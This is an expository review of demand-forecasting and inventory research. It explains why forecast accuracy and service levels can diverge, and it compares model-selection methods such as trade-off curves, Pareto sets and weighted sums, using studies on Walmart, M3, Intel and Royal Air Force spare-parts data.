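*Choice under uncertainty* recommends keeping a forecast separate from the targets and plans based on it. In its example, a company expects to sell 100,000 units, sets its sales team a target of 110,000 and orders 120,000 in case demand is high. All three figures can be sensible, but only the first is a forecast. If the company recorded 120,000 as its forecast, the finance department could not tell that 20,000 of those units were a precaution.

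A percentage increase is also a poor way to decide where to hold extra stock. Consider two items with a seven-month protection period and a 90% service target. The first is predictable, selling 1,000 units a month with a standard deviation of 50. If its monthly errors are unrelated, it needs about 170 units of safety stock, but raising its forecast by 20% adds 1,400. The second is the unpredictable part that sells 3 units in 30% of months. It needs 5.7 units above its mean demand, but the same increase adds only 1.3.

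Sanders and Graman (2009), in *Quantifying costs of forecast errors*, simulated a labour-intensive warehouse using cost data from a real one. Bias affected costs considerably more than the spread of the errors did. Some bias in the cheaper direction saved money, but beyond a certain point costs rose quickly, and too much bias appeared to be worse than none. High bias was particularly harmful when the forecast errors were already large.

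A hidden buffer also makes it easy for several people to protect against the same risk. For example, a salesperson might add 10% to be safe, a planner might add another 10%, and the software would then calculate safety stock on top. In a project for the drug company Roche, Escuder and Karanam recommended dealing with forecast bias before calculating safety stock, and recording the reasons for manual changes to the forecast or the safety stock.

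### Keeping the forecast and the buffer separate

These problems suggest an objection to the claim that accuracy and service conflict. If the company keeps its forecast unbiased and chooses the safety stock separately, it should be able to use the most accurate model and still reach any service target.

In the simplest cases this is right. The coffee shop's two biased models have the same random errors, so both have an order-up-to level of 150 once their forecasts are corrected to 40 bags. On the ship, a planner can report expected demand of 5.4 units and add a separate buffer of 3.6. The ship then carries 9 units and has the same 95% fill rate as with the forecast of 9, and the finance department still gets the expected demand.

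Four conditions make this work:

- The forecast is unbiased for each item, not just on average over all items. If half the items are 20% too high and the other half 20% too low, the total can look perfect while the second half run out.
- The planner sets the buffer from errors in total demand over the whole protection period. Prak and colleagues found that the usual shortcuts can leave safety stock up to 30% too low even when the forecast is unbiased.
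- The planner has a reliable estimate of how often large errors occur, especially for intermittent items.
- Someone is able to correct the forecast or adjust the buffer when either is wrong.

If the forecasts are unbiased and their errors follow a bell curve, accuracy is a good guide to service. The models then differ only in the spread of their errors, which the RMSE over the protection period measures. For items with lumpy demand, the planner still has to compare the high quantiles, because two models with the same RMSE can need different amounts of stock.

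Choosing a different safety factor for each model only partly solves the problem. When Chin and colleagues did this, the conflict between accuracy and service weakened but didn't reverse. Even with the largest safety factor they tried, TimesFM and the weighted moving average completed only 57–63% of orders, while methods that over-forecast reached 97–98%. This shows that a larger safety factor can't always make up for a low forecast. One likely reason is that the factor multiplies each model's own estimate of σ, which may be too small. The result doesn't refute the case for separation, because these forecasts were biased.

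The history of errors is often too short to set a buffer reliably. *Beyond recency and magnitude* calculates how many replenishment cycles a company needs to estimate a 98% cycle service level to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence:

1.96² × 0.98 × 0.02 / 0.02² ≈ 188 cycles.

The consumer-goods company in that study was using one year of errors, but the researchers said it needed three to four. Older errors may no longer be relevant, though. A statistical test found that the distribution of errors differed between years in 44% of comparisons. For about 90% of products, the errors had moved closer to zero, become less spread out, or both. A buffer based on all four years could therefore be too large for the current forecasts, while one based on the latest year might not cover rare but serious errors.

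New products have even less history to draw on. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues started with 218 products but could calculate a usable safety stock for only 153, which made up 96% of production volume. Of the rest, 21 had too few records. Another 23, mostly new products with low sales, had been forecast so far above demand that the calculation could give an unrealistically low or even negative safety stock, because the forecast in effect already contained more than enough buffer. The remaining 21 would have needed more than a month's sales as safety stock, which the researchers considered too risky because the goods might become obsolete.

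Sometimes planners aren't allowed to correct the forecast. *Setting Safety-Stock Targets at Intel in the Presence of Forecast Bias* (Manary and Willems, 2008) describes an Intel division where the sales and marketing department loaded its forecasts directly into the planning system. The forecasts were biased, but the planners could change only the inventory target. A standard safety-stock calculation assumes an unbiased forecast and would have given the wrong amount of stock, so Manary and Willems developed a way to adjust the target for the bias.

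Intel later applied a similar idea to its best-selling boxed processors. The procedure in *Correcting Heterogeneous and Biased Forecast Error at Intel for Supply Chain Optimization* allowed for bias, uneven errors and errors that didn't follow a bell curve, and it reduced safety stock by about 15%. Manary and colleagues (2019) describe a later Intel system for managing more than $1 billion of finished goods. It removes forecast bias automatically and uses similar past products to help forecast demand.

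## Comparing models on service, stock and accuracy together

A model may give better service only because using it results in more stock. To compare models fairly, a planner needs to know what service each could give at the same level of stock. The planner can find this by running the inventory simulation several times for each model, with a different safety factor each time, and plotting service against average stock to get a trade-off curve.

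The table gives five such points for the coffee shop, assuming that errors follow a bell curve and that customers wait for backorders. The low and high forecasts come from the two biased models in the previous section. The erratic forecast is right on average but has larger random errors.

| Model | Average forecast | σ over three weeks | Recorded safety stock | Bags left just before a delivery | Fill rate |
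|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low forecast | 37 | 23.4 | 30 | 23 | 94.1% |
| Low forecast | 37 | 23.4 | 54 | 45 | 99.4% |
| High forecast | 45 | 23.4 | 30 | 45 | 99.4% |
| Erratic forecast | 40 | 30 | 44 | 45 | 97.6% |
| Erratic forecast | 40 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 99.4% |

With 30 bags of safety stock each, the high model seems much better than the low one. If the shop adds 24 bags to the low model's safety stock, the two give identical results, because both lie on the same curve. For a single product, a constant bias moves a model along its curve without changing the curve.

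Larger random errors do change the curve. With the same stock of 45 bags, the erratic forecast leaves almost four times as much demand unmet as the other two. It needs a third more stock to reach the same service level of 99.4%. Both comparisons are fair. A manager with a fixed budget will probably prefer the first, while one with a fixed service target will prefer the second.

Biases usually differ from product to product, and a single safety factor can't offset them all, so bias can also shift the curve for a range of products. Curves can also cross, since one model may need less stock at 90% service and another at 98%. The planner should then compare the models over the service levels at which the company expects to operate.

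A trade-off curve shows what service a model could reach, but a planner has to choose the safety factor before knowing the demand. *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* therefore plots the gap between target and achieved service alongside stock and lost sales. On Walmart data, a Poisson model had the smallest gap and the least stock of nine individual models, but it lost the most sales.

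### Simple smoothing against a damped trend

Gardner used trade-off curves to compare forecasting models for 5,661 items in the military supply system, which together accounted for more than 80% of customers' requests. The models included simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts the same demand for every future quarter, and a damped trend, which continues the recent trend but gradually flattens it:

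forecast m quarters ahead = level + trend × (φ + φ² + … + φᵐ).

If the damping parameter φ is 0, the damped trend method is the same as simple smoothing, and if φ is 1, the trend continues in a straight line. Gardner used a φ of 0.6. For an item with a current level of 100 units and a trend of 10 more each quarter, simple smoothing forecasts 100 units for the sixth quarter, the damped trend forecasts 114 and the straight line forecasts 160. These differences matter because lead times in this system normally ran from four to eight quarters.

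The damped trend gave the shortest average delay at every level of investment. With $420 million of stock, the average delay was 26 days with the damped trend, 32 with simple smoothing and 41 with a naive forecast. With the damped trend, the system could instead keep the 32-day delay and reduce its stock to about $390 million. Gardner put the cost of the simulation work at no more than $150,000, and managers planned to adopt the damped trend.

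Simple smoothing fell behind when demand was rising or had jumped to a new level. The straight-line trend reacted to jumps but then overshot, and did worse than simple smoothing.

Gardner chose each model's settings by simulating delays over the same nine years that supplied the results, so the reported delays may be somewhat optimistic. The damped trend could also have had a small advantage because it had two settings to tune, while simple smoothing had one. However, the settings chosen on a sample of 1,000 items were also the best for all 5,661.

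That study doesn't show whether the most accurate model gave the best service, because it gives no accuracy scores. Acar and Gardner measured both accuracy and service for a global manufacturer of lubricants and fuel additives. They had 25 monthly series of demand for chemical components at four plants. They fitted three models to three years of data and simulated production, shipping and customer orders over a fourth year. For each model, they ran the simulation with five levels of safety stock and 20 random patterns of transport delays and machine breakdowns.

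The company's managers cared most about weighted lateness, the number of tons on backorder multiplied by the days late. They considered a total supply-chain cost of about $115 million appropriate, so the table compares the models at that cost. The accuracy measure is MASE, and lower values are better.

| Model | MASE, all series | MASE, four critical components | Weighted lateness, ton-days | Late orders |
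|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothing | 0.95 | 1.06 | 134,000 | 7,600 |
| Damped trend | 1.04 | 1.00 | 118,000 | 6,100 |
| Straight-line trend | 1.15 | 1.23 | – | – |

Simple smoothing was the most accurate across all the series, but the damped trend gave better service at any given cost. The straight-line trend couldn't meet the cost target at a reasonable service level. As safety stock increased, the differences between the models shrank.

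Part of the explanation may be that the overall average gave minor components as much weight as major ones. On the four critical components, which made up about three-quarters of production, the damped trend was the most accurate, followed by simple smoothing and then the straight-line trend. The models ranked in the same order on service. With only three models, this match could be a coincidence, and Acar and Gardner saw no way to predict service or cost from average accuracy.

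Their main explanation is that products compete for the same machines. If the company forecasts too little demand for one component, it has to use capacity meant for others, which may then run short. Forecasting too much can also cause shortages, because the machines are making something nobody needs yet. An error measure that scores each product separately can't capture these effects.

### Ways to choose one model

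The choice is easy when one model has the best curve throughout, but harder when curves cross or when the planner also cares about accuracy, perhaps because the finance department uses the same forecast. The planner can start by removing any model that is Pareto-dominated, meaning that another model is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The remaining models form the Pareto set. This step assumes only that the planner has chosen the right objectives, but it often leaves several models, and tends to leave more as the number of objectives grows.

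A planner can usually identify a single best model by multiplying the units left over and the units short by their unit costs and picking the model with the lowest total. This method assumes the company knows both costs and would accept any amount of bad service if it saved enough money. Gardner considered the cost of delay very difficult to measure in any inventory system. He varied the cost inputs to draw the curves and let managers decide where on the curve to operate.

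A planner can avoid putting a price on shortages by setting a minimum level of service, or service floor, and choosing the model that reaches it with the least stock. This suits a contract with a penalty for missing a target. For illustration, Chin and colleagues use a floor that requires at least 80% of the equipment fleets to have at least 80% of their orders completed. Under a 90% floor, a model with 89.9% service fails and one with 90.1% passes, even though a difference that small may be due to chance. Service above the floor also doesn't count in a model's favor. The method works best if the planner first adjusts each model's safety factor so that all of them just reach the floor, and then compares their stock.

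To calculate a weighted score, the planner puts each measure on a common scale, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results. The weights determine how much extra stock the company would accept for a given improvement in service or accuracy. People often choose the weights before seeing the available trade-offs. Petropoulos and colleagues used a combined score for the M3 series.

A planner can avoid deciding how much of one measure is worth how much of another by ranking the models on each measure and averaging the ranks. This treats every measure as equally important and ignores the size of the gaps, so a model can rank one place below another whether it is 0.1% worse or 50% worse. Ranks can also make differences between models look more certain than the data support. Chin and colleagues ranked the accuracy of their 38 methods within each of 31 demand patterns and averaged the results.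 By a standard statistical test, two methods' average ranks had to differ by 10.9 places to be significantly different, but the top 20 methods all lay within 9.1 places of each other.

### Why weighted sums miss some compromises

A weighted sum can rule out a good compromise whatever weights the planner chooses. Suppose three models have the following scores, where 0 is best and 1 is worst:

| Model | Stock | Shortages |
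|---|---|---|
| Lean | 0 | 1 |
| Generous | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 |

None of the three models dominates another. If stock has weight w and shortages have weight 1 − w, the lean model's total is 1 − w, the generous model's is w and the compromise's is always 0.6. Either w or 1 − w is at most 0.5, so the compromise never has the lowest total.

On a graph of stock against shortages, the compromise lies above the straight line joining the other two models. A frontier that bulges outwards like this is non-convex, and a weighted sum skips the models on the bulge. De Weck and Willcox note in lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that trying more weights doesn't help. They add that even where a weighted sum can find solutions, evenly spaced weights often produce a cluster of similar ones.

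Other formulas can select the compromise. If the planner judges each model by its worst score, the compromise wins because its worst score is 0.6, while each of the others has a worst score of 1. Achievement scalarizing functions typically work this way, using the worst weighted distance from a goal. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) compares these functions and two other alternatives with weighted sums on one convex and one concave frontier.

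### Combining forecasts with several objectives

Wang and colleagues go a step further and use the Pareto set to build forecasts. They start with four probabilistic forecasts of each product's demand. Two are bootstraps, which resample past demand: the Willemain bootstrap estimates when demand will occur and how large it will be, and the Zhou bootstrap resamples the gaps between demands and their sizes. The other two assume a Poisson or a negative binomial distribution with a mean that changes over time. (The negative binomial allows for more variable demand.)

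A combined forecast is a weighted average of the four probabilities:

F(n) = w₁F₁(n) + w₂F₂(n) + w₃F₃(n) + w₄F₄(n),

where F(n) is the probability that demand will be n or less. No weight can be negative, and they add up to 1. If two forecasts with equal weights put the chance of selling two units or fewer at 70% and 90%, the combined forecast puts it at 80%.

The stocking rule is the newsvendor rule for a single period, applied to the combined forecast. The researchers compared five ways to set the weights:

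- The simple average gives each forecast a weight of one quarter.
- The accuracy-only combination minimises the ranked probability score (RPS).
- The cost-only combination minimises the total cost of leftovers and shortages.
- The two-objective combination considers the RPS and total cost.
- The three-objective combination considers the RPS, the units left over and the units short.

Finding the accuracy-only weights is a standard calculation because the RPS changes smoothly with the weights. Cost changes in steps, because a small change in the weights may leave the 90% quantile at 3 units while a slightly larger one may move it to 4. Cost can therefore have several low points. The researchers searched for the lowest cost with particle swarm optimisation, which moves many trial solutions around and draws them towards the best found so far.

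For the two- and three-objective combinations, they used the genetic algorithm NSGA-III. It begins with a population of possible weights and creates new ones by mixing and altering them. It then sorts them into layers, where the top layer contains those that no others dominate, the next contains those that only the top layer dominates, and so on. The algorithm keeps the upper layers, and when it has to choose within a layer, it uses reference points to keep the solutions spread out. After many generations, the top layer approximates the Pareto set.

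To choose one solution from the set, the researchers rescaled each objective so that the best value was about 0 and the worst was 1. They then picked the solution closest to the ideal point, where every objective is 0. For example, a solution with scores of 0.3 and 0.4 is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 from that point, so they would choose it over one with scores of 0 and 0.9, which is 0.9 away.

In an appendix, they compare this method with one that judges each solution by its weakest objective. The ideal-point method did better on 9 of 12 results for the three-objective combination but on only 5 of 12 for the two-objective one. Its choices cost 0.1% to 0.6% less than the average solution in the Pareto set, so the selection method made little difference to cost.

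### Nine forecasts of Walmart sales

The first test used daily sales for 28,903 Walmart product-store combinations. The researchers set the weights on 56 days of sales and tested them on the next 28. They left out 1,587 series with no sales in those 56 days, although a real company would still have to decide how much of those products to stock.

The table shows the results with a holding cost of 1 and a shortage cost of 9. The study defines the stock figures as daily averages, but their size suggests that they are totals for the 28 days.

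| Forecast | RPS | Units left over | Units short | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willemain bootstrap | 1.336 | 69.88 | 3.869 | 104.70 |
| Zhou bootstrap | 1.176 | 66.98 | 3.720 | 100.46 |
| Poisson | 1.129 | 46.10 | 5.311 | 93.90 |
| Negative binomial | 1.235 | 63.92 | 3.732 | 97.50 |
| Simple average | 1.186 | 60.44 | 3.722 | 93.94 |
| Accuracy-only | 1.161 | 57.79 | 4.010 | 93.88 |
| Cost-only | 1.668 | 54.83 | 4.162 | 92.29 |
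| Two-objective | 1.134 | 55.70 | 4.075 | 92.37 |
| Three-objective | 1.126 | 54.96 | 4.167 | 92.46 |

(The published table gives 8.04 units short for the simple average, which is the figure for a different cost setting. A cost of 93.94 implies 3.72.)

The three-objective combination dominates six of the other forecasts on RPS and total cost. The accuracy-only combination, for example, has both a worse RPS and a higher cost. The only other undominated forecasts are the cost-only and two-objective combinations, because both have slightly lower total costs than the three-objective combination.

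If the planner instead treats leftovers and shortages as separate objectives, seven of the nine forecasts are not dominated by any other. The simple average dominates the other two, the negative binomial model and the Willemain bootstrap, on all three measures. Poisson is not dominated because it has the fewest leftovers, and the Zhou bootstrap is not dominated because it has the fewest shortages. With the misprinted figure of 8.04 units short, the simple average would be dominated and the negative binomial model would not.

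Different rules pick different winners from this table:

- The cost-only combination has the lowest total cost.
- If the company allows at most 4.1 units short, the two-objective combination needs the least stock. If it allows only 4.0, the simple average does.
- The two multi-objective combinations tie for the best average rank over the four columns. But cost is calculated from leftovers and shortages, so including it counts them twice. Without the cost column, the three-objective combination ties with Poisson.
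- A score that rescales the RPS, leftovers and shortages from 0 to 1 and weights them equally favours the two-objective combination. If the planner removes the cost-only combination from the table, the three-objective one wins, even though neither forecast has changed. The cost-only combination's very poor RPS had stretched the scale and made the other differences in RPS look small.

A weighted sum misses the accuracy-only combination. No other forecast beats it on both leftovers and shortages, yet it isn't the cheapest at any shortage cost. With the stock in this table and a holding cost of 1, Poisson is cheapest up to a shortage cost of about 7.6, the cost-only combination from there to 9.9, the two-objective combination from there to 13.5, and the simple average above that.

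Wang and colleagues also tested true shortage costs 10% and 20% above and below the company's assumed value of 9, and concluded that the rankings were largely stable. When the true cost was 20% lower, however, the single Poisson model became the cheapest of the nine forecasts.

### Is accuracy worth paying for?

The cost-only combination is 0.2% cheaper than the three-objective one, but its RPS is 48% worse. At first sight, the better RPS seems worth the extra 0.2% in cost.

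Whether the three-objective combination's better RPS is useful depends on what the company does with the forecast. A company that only ever stocks the 90% quantile gains nothing from it, and the cost-only combination has slightly fewer leftovers and slightly fewer shortages. The better RPS becomes useful if the company later changes its service target or if other departments use the forecast, because RPS reflects the accuracy of the whole distribution.

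The 48% gap is also unusually large. The RPS of a weighted average can't be worse than the same weighted average of the individual scores. The worst individual forecast scored 1.336 overall, so the cost-only combination could reach 1.668 only if its weights differed between products and often favoured a forecast that was poor for that product. *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand*, an earlier study by three of the same researchers, combined nine forecasts of the same Walmart sales and found no comparable gap. At the same unit costs, its cost-optimised combination had an RPS of 1.130, against 1.124 for the simple average. In the newer study, the gap was only 5% when the shortage cost was 4. Ignoring accuracy can therefore harm a forecast's distribution, but 48% is a poor guide to how much.

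The earlier study also found it hard to improve on the simple average, which cost 0.3% to 1.3% more than the cost-optimised combination. With the four forecasts in the newer study, the difference on Walmart data was 0.7% to 2.4%. Before running a complicated search for weights, a planner should check that it beats equal weights by enough to justify the work.

### When the multi-objective combinations win

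Wang and colleagues repeated their test with shortage costs of 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to service targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. They also used 5,000 monthly series of demand for Royal Air Force spare parts. For these series, they fitted the forecasts to the first 72 months, set the weights on the next six and tested them on the last six. They had no cost data for the parts, so they used the same unit costs as for Walmart.

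| Data and shortage cost | Cheapest forecast | Extra cost of the three-objective combination | Best average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart, 4 | Poisson | 1.9% | Poisson |
| Walmart, 9 | Cost-only | 0.2% | Two- and three-objective, tied |
| Walmart, 19 | Cost-only | 0.2% | Three-objective |
| Air Force, 4 | Willemain bootstrap | 10.9% | Two- and three-objective, tied |
| Air Force, 9 | Negative binomial | 2.2% | Three-objective |
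| Air Force, 19 | Accuracy-only | 1.3% | Accuracy-only |

The researchers say that the multi-objective combinations had the best average ranks on the Walmart data. This is true at the two higher shortage costs but not at a shortage cost of 4, where the single Poisson model ranked first on the RPS, cost and leftovers and seventh on shortages. Its average rank was 2.5, compared with 3.25 for the two-objective combination and 5 for the three-objective one, which came sixth of the nine.

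The text and tables are also inconsistent on the Air Force data. The text describes Poisson as the cheapest individual model at a shortage cost of 9, but the table gives a lower cost for the negative binomial model (70.93) than for Poisson (72.08).

Neither multi-objective combination was the cheapest in any of the six tests. But they rarely did badly on any measure, and in four tests at least one of them had the best average rank. This makes them a reasonable choice for a company that can't decide between its objectives. The evidence is limited because each dataset had only one test period, and a difference of 0.2% could easily disappear in another month.

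### Why the cheapest choice can be an empty shelf

The 10.9% gap on the Air Force data comes from a forecast that resulted in almost no stock. The table shows four of the nine forecasts with a holding cost of 1 and a shortage cost of 4.

| Forecast | Units left over | Units short | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willemain bootstrap | 0.20 | 7.64 | 30.77 |
| Negative binomial | 1.21 | 7.57 | 31.50 |
| Three-objective | 5.35 | 7.19 | 34.13 |
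| Poisson | 11.21 | 6.66 | 37.83 |

An empty shelf can meet the 80% service target that these unit costs imply. The target is the 80% quantile of demand in a single month, and 90% of the monthly figures for these parts are zero. Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026) report in *fable.intermittent* that half the parts average at least 10.5 months between demands.

If a part has a 90% chance of no demand next month, the 80% quantile of its demand is zero. A company that stocks to that quantile holds nothing and avoids a shortage in 90% of months, but it supplies none of the units customers ask for.

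The costs lead to the same answer. If customers need one unit of the part in 10% of months, keeping one in stock costs an average of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 a month, while keeping none costs 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. With a shortage cost of 9, the two choices cost the same. With a shortage cost of 19, keeping none costs 1.9 a month, and the part is worth stocking.

Holding no stock is therefore the best choice in the simulation, but probably the wrong one for an air force, because a missing part that grounds an aircraft is likely to cost far more than four months of storage. The simulation also treats each month separately, as if new parts could always arrive in time for the next one. With a protection period of seven months, the chance of no demand would be only 0.9⁷, or 48%, so the 80% quantile would be at least one unit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their single-period set-up doesn't directly apply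 to more complex inventory systems.

Requiring a minimum fill rate would have exposed the problem, but requiring 80% cycle service would not have, because that measure counts a month without demand as a success.

When the shortage cost was 19, the accuracy-only combination was cheapest, at 132.51, compared with 132.67 for the simple average. The researchers had chosen the cost-only combination's weights to minimise cost, but it came to 135.89, more than the single Poisson model.

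The short tuning period probably explains this. A part demanded once every 10.5 months on average has about a 55% chance of no demand in six months. When there is no demand, the cheapest weights are those that lead to the least stock, which doesn't help prepare for the next order. The study left out Walmart products with no sales in the tuning period but reports no similar step for the spare parts. A planner could set one group of weights for many such parts, or use the simple average, which needs no tuning data.

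## What comparisons on retail and other regular demand have found

The nearly empty shelves in the Air Force test came from demand that was zero in nine months out of ten. For goods that sell more regularly, more accurate forecasting methods usually also give better service, though accuracy and service are only loosely related. Much of the evidence comes from two forecasting competitions, M3 and M5, whose organisers scored only the forecasts. Other researchers have since applied stocking rules to the same data.

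### Eleven methods on monthly industrial data

Petropoulos and colleagues used 334 monthly industry series from M3, of which 256 record sales, shipments or production. Some of the others describe services, which nobody can keep in stock, but the results were similar without them. The researchers treat the data as totals over many businesses, so demand is probably smoother than it would be for a single product.

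They compared eleven methods:

- The naive method repeats last month's demand.
- Simple smoothing, Holt's method (the straight-line trend) and the damped trend are the three models that Acar and Gardner compared. Holt-Winters adds a seasonal pattern to Holt's method.
- Theta, which won the M3 competition, is equivalent to simple smoothing with a steady drift.
- ETS chooses automatically among exponential smoothing models. AutoARIMA does the same among ARIMA models, which predict demand from its recent values and recent forecast errors.
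- MAPA forecasts demand by month, by two months, by quarter and so on up to a year, and combines the results.
- Two simple averages combine ETS with AutoARIMA, and simple smoothing with Holt's method and the damped trend.

The simulation used an order-up-to rule with lead times of 1 to 12 months and cycle service targets of 90%, 95% and 99%. Customers waited for anything out of stock. The researchers measured accuracy by sMAPE and by MASE, which they scaled by the error of a forecast that repeats demand from the same month of the previous year.

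They measured bias by the average percentage error. By this measure, all eleven methods forecast too high, by 2.5% to 3.7%, but percentages exaggerate over-forecasting. If demand is 50 one month and 150 the next, a forecast of 100 for both is right on average, yet its average percentage error is 33% too high. The naive method had the least bias but was among the three least accurate.

### Why some forecasts make orders jump

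The study also measured how much a company's orders vary from month to month, which matters to the supplier who has to fill them. Under an order-up-to rule with constant safety stock,

order = latest demand + change in the lead-time forecast.

If the lead time is 12 months and demand rises from 100 units to 110, the naive method raises its forecast for each of the 12 months by 10 units, so the company orders 110 + 120 = 230 units. A method that raises its forecast by only a tenth of the change in demand adds 12 units instead of 120, so the company orders 122. Planners use the term "bullwhip effect" for orders varying more than demand.

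Petropoulos and colleagues combined three results into one score:

score = √( [ (H / average H)² + (V / average V)² + (average S / S)² ] / 3 ).

H is the holding cost, V is the variance of orders and S is the share of months that end with stock on hand. The averages are over all eleven methods, so a typical method scores about 1. Lower scores are better, so the researchers inverted the service term, for which higher values are better. They squared the terms because they believed that large stocks, shortages and swings in orders cost disproportionately more than small ones.

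They left out the cost of backorders because it is hard to estimate and overlaps with service. They also left out the variance of stock, which overlaps with the variance of orders.

The table gives MASE and the combined score, averaged over all lead times. The order variance is for a 12-month lead time and follows from the study's figures and the formula for orders.

| Method | MASE | Rank | Order variance, as a multiple of demand variance | Combined score | Rank |
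|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPA | 0.832 | 2 | 13 | 0.930 | 1 |
| Theta | 0.862 | 4 | 31 | 0.952 | 2 |
| ETS and AutoARIMA, averaged | 0.827 | 1 | 27 | 0.962 | 3 |
| Simple smoothing | 0.865 | 5 | 25 | 0.976 | 4 |
| Three smoothing methods, averaged | 0.884 | 8 | 36 | 0.980 | 5 |
| Damped trend | 0.883 | 7 | 35 | 0.986 | 6 |
| ETS | 0.851 | 3 | 32 | 0.991 | 7 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.880 | 6 | 24 | 1.004 | 8 |
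| Holt | 0.961 | 11 | 61 | 1.134 | 9 |
| Holt-Winters | 0.960 | 10 | 50 | 1.183 | 10 |
| Naive | 0.945 | 9 | 90 | 1.819 | 11 |

The rankings by accuracy and by combined score had a correlation of 0.78. Most of the agreement came from Naive, Holt and Holt-Winters, which were the bottom three on both. Among the other eight methods the correlation was only 0.52, which could easily be due to chance. Accuracy was therefore useful for identifying the methods to avoid, but much less useful for choosing among the rest. ETS, for example, was third on accuracy and seventh on the combined score.

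Combining forecasts generally worked well. Petropoulos and colleagues count MAPA, Theta and the two simple averages as combinations, and all four finished in the top five. They write that all four ranked higher on the combined score than on MASE, but the average of ETS and AutoARIMA fell from first on MASE to third on the combined score. They conclude that the simple averages beat the methods they were built from. The average of ETS and AutoARIMA did, but the average of three smoothing methods scored slightly worse than simple smoothing alone.

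### How much of the score is service

The combined score depends much more on orders than on service. When average service is 85%, a method with 80% service has a sum of squares only 0.13 higher than a typical method's. Twice the average order variance raises the sum by 3. Poor service can't explain a score as bad as the naive method's 1.819, so the cause is probably its erratic orders.

The researchers tried 1,000 other sets of weights, with each measure counting for between 20% and 50% of the total, and the rankings changed little. But order variance can outweigh service even when it counts for only 20%. For a shop whose supplier doesn't mind irregular orders, the trade-off curves of service against holding cost are a better guide than the rankings.

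Naive, Holt and Holt-Winters were also among the worst methods on those curves. MAPA was among the best at short lead times but only average at 12 months. AutoARIMA did well at lead times of three months or more, although it ranked sixth on MASE and eighth on the combined score. Simple smoothing, the damped trend, Theta and the average of three smoothing methods performed similarly.

Service fell below target, especially with a three-month lead time, because the forecast errors were not normally distributed. A planner who had promised 95% service would have needed a higher safety factor, whichever forecasting method ranked first.

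The best method also depended on the type of demand. Simple smoothing ranked joint second on series with neither trend nor seasonality and second on those with only seasonality, but seventh or eighth on those with a trend. Holt's method, which is designed to follow trends, ranked ninth or tenth on the series with a trend. MAPA had the best average score in three of the four groups but ranked eighth on the 122 series with only seasonality. The method that performs best overall can therefore be a poor choice for a company whose products all follow the same seasonal pattern.

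### Ordering exactly the forecast at Walmart

*Beyond Accuracy* reports a closer match between forecast accuracy and service level. It compared seven models on the last 28 days of the M5 data for one food department in Walmart's California stores. The simulated shop stocked exactly the amount forecast for each day, without safety stock, and carried nothing over to the next day.

Two of the models are neural networks. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes past sales in sequence, and a temporal convolutional network applies learned filters to them. Gradient boosting and XGBoost add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The costs below assume that each leftover unit costs 1 and each missing unit costs 2 or 5.

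| Model | RMSE | MAE | Bias, units a day | Cost, shortage at 2 | Cost, shortage at 5 | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2.91 | 1.51 | 0.00 | 2.26 | 4.52 | 53.4% |
| ARIMA | 2.64 | 1.49 | +0.10 | 2.18 | 4.26 | 57.2% |
| Holt-Winters | 2.68 | 1.49 | +0.13 | 2.16 | 4.18 | 58.3% |
| Gradient boosting | 2.30 | 1.29 | +0.01 | 1.93 | 3.85 | 60.5% |
| XGBoost | 2.29 | 1.29 | +0.01 | 1.93 | 3.84 | 60.6% |
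| LSTM | 2.21 | 1.24 | +0.01 | 1.86 | 3.70 | 62.0% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 2.26 | 1.29 | +0.10 | 1.89 | 3.67 | 63.2% |

Bias, which the study doesn't report, can be calculated from its costs as average leftovers minus average shortages. When the per-unit shortage cost rises by 3, the total cost rises by three times the average number of units short. Subtracting the cost of shortages from the total leaves the cost of leftovers.

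Models with a lower RMSE generally had lower costs and higher fill rates. However, when the convolutional network was compared with the LSTM, and Holt-Winters with ARIMA, the model with the higher RMSE had the higher fill rate and also ordered more.

This close match is largely a matter of arithmetic. As in the ship example, the MAE is the average number left over plus the average number short. The shortage is therefore (MAE − bias) / 2, which gives

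fill rate = 1 − (MAE − bias) / (2 × average demand)

cost = (b + h) / 2 × MAE − (b − h) / 2 × bias,

where h is the cost of a leftover unit and b is the cost of a missing one. If all the models were unbiased, the one with the lowest MAE would have to give the lowest cost and the highest fill rate. The experiment shows that the neural networks predicted these sales better than the older methods did, and how much that was worth under this rule. It is weak evidence that accuracy leads to better service under other stocking rules.

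The shortage cost couldn't affect service either, because the shop never used it to decide how much to order. At a shortage cost of 5, the newsvendor rule would stock the 83% quantile of demand, and at 10 the 91% quantile. The shop stocked the point forecast in both cases and left more than a third of demand unmet with every model, which few grocers would accept. With safety stock, the ranking would depend partly on how well each model predicted unusually busy days, which these results don't measure. The paper also describes a two-stage simulation with a distribution centre and stores but gives no figures from it.

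### When shortages cost more than leftovers

In the cost formula, a less accurate model is cheaper if its bias is higher by more than

(b + h) / (b − h) × the difference in MAE,

as long as a shortage costs more than a leftover. The convolutional network's MAE is 0.05 higher than the LSTM's, and its bias is 0.09 higher. At a shortage cost of 2, its bias would have to be 0.15 higher, so the LSTM is cheaper. At a shortage cost of 5, a difference of 0.075 is enough, and the convolutional network is cheaper. When the two unit costs are equal, bias drops out and the MAE alone decides.

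Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, found a similar pattern with a more realistic stocking rule. They produced quantile forecasts for the M5 data with several popular methods, fed them into an order-up-to rule, and counted the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales. Accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost about as much as losing sales, or more. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method wasn't always the best choice, especially with short lead times, short review intervals and intermittent demand.

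One reason short lead times weaken the link may be that customers buy whole units. Suppose customers arrive at random and buy an average of 0.4 units of a product a day. One model forecasts 0.4 and another only 0.2. If the shop restocks every day and aims for the 90% quantile of a Poisson distribution, it stocks one unit under either model, so the forecasting error does no harm. If one order has to cover 28 days, the shop stocks 16 units under the first model but only 9 under the second. Average demand over those 28 days is 11.2 units, so the second model causes frequent shortages.

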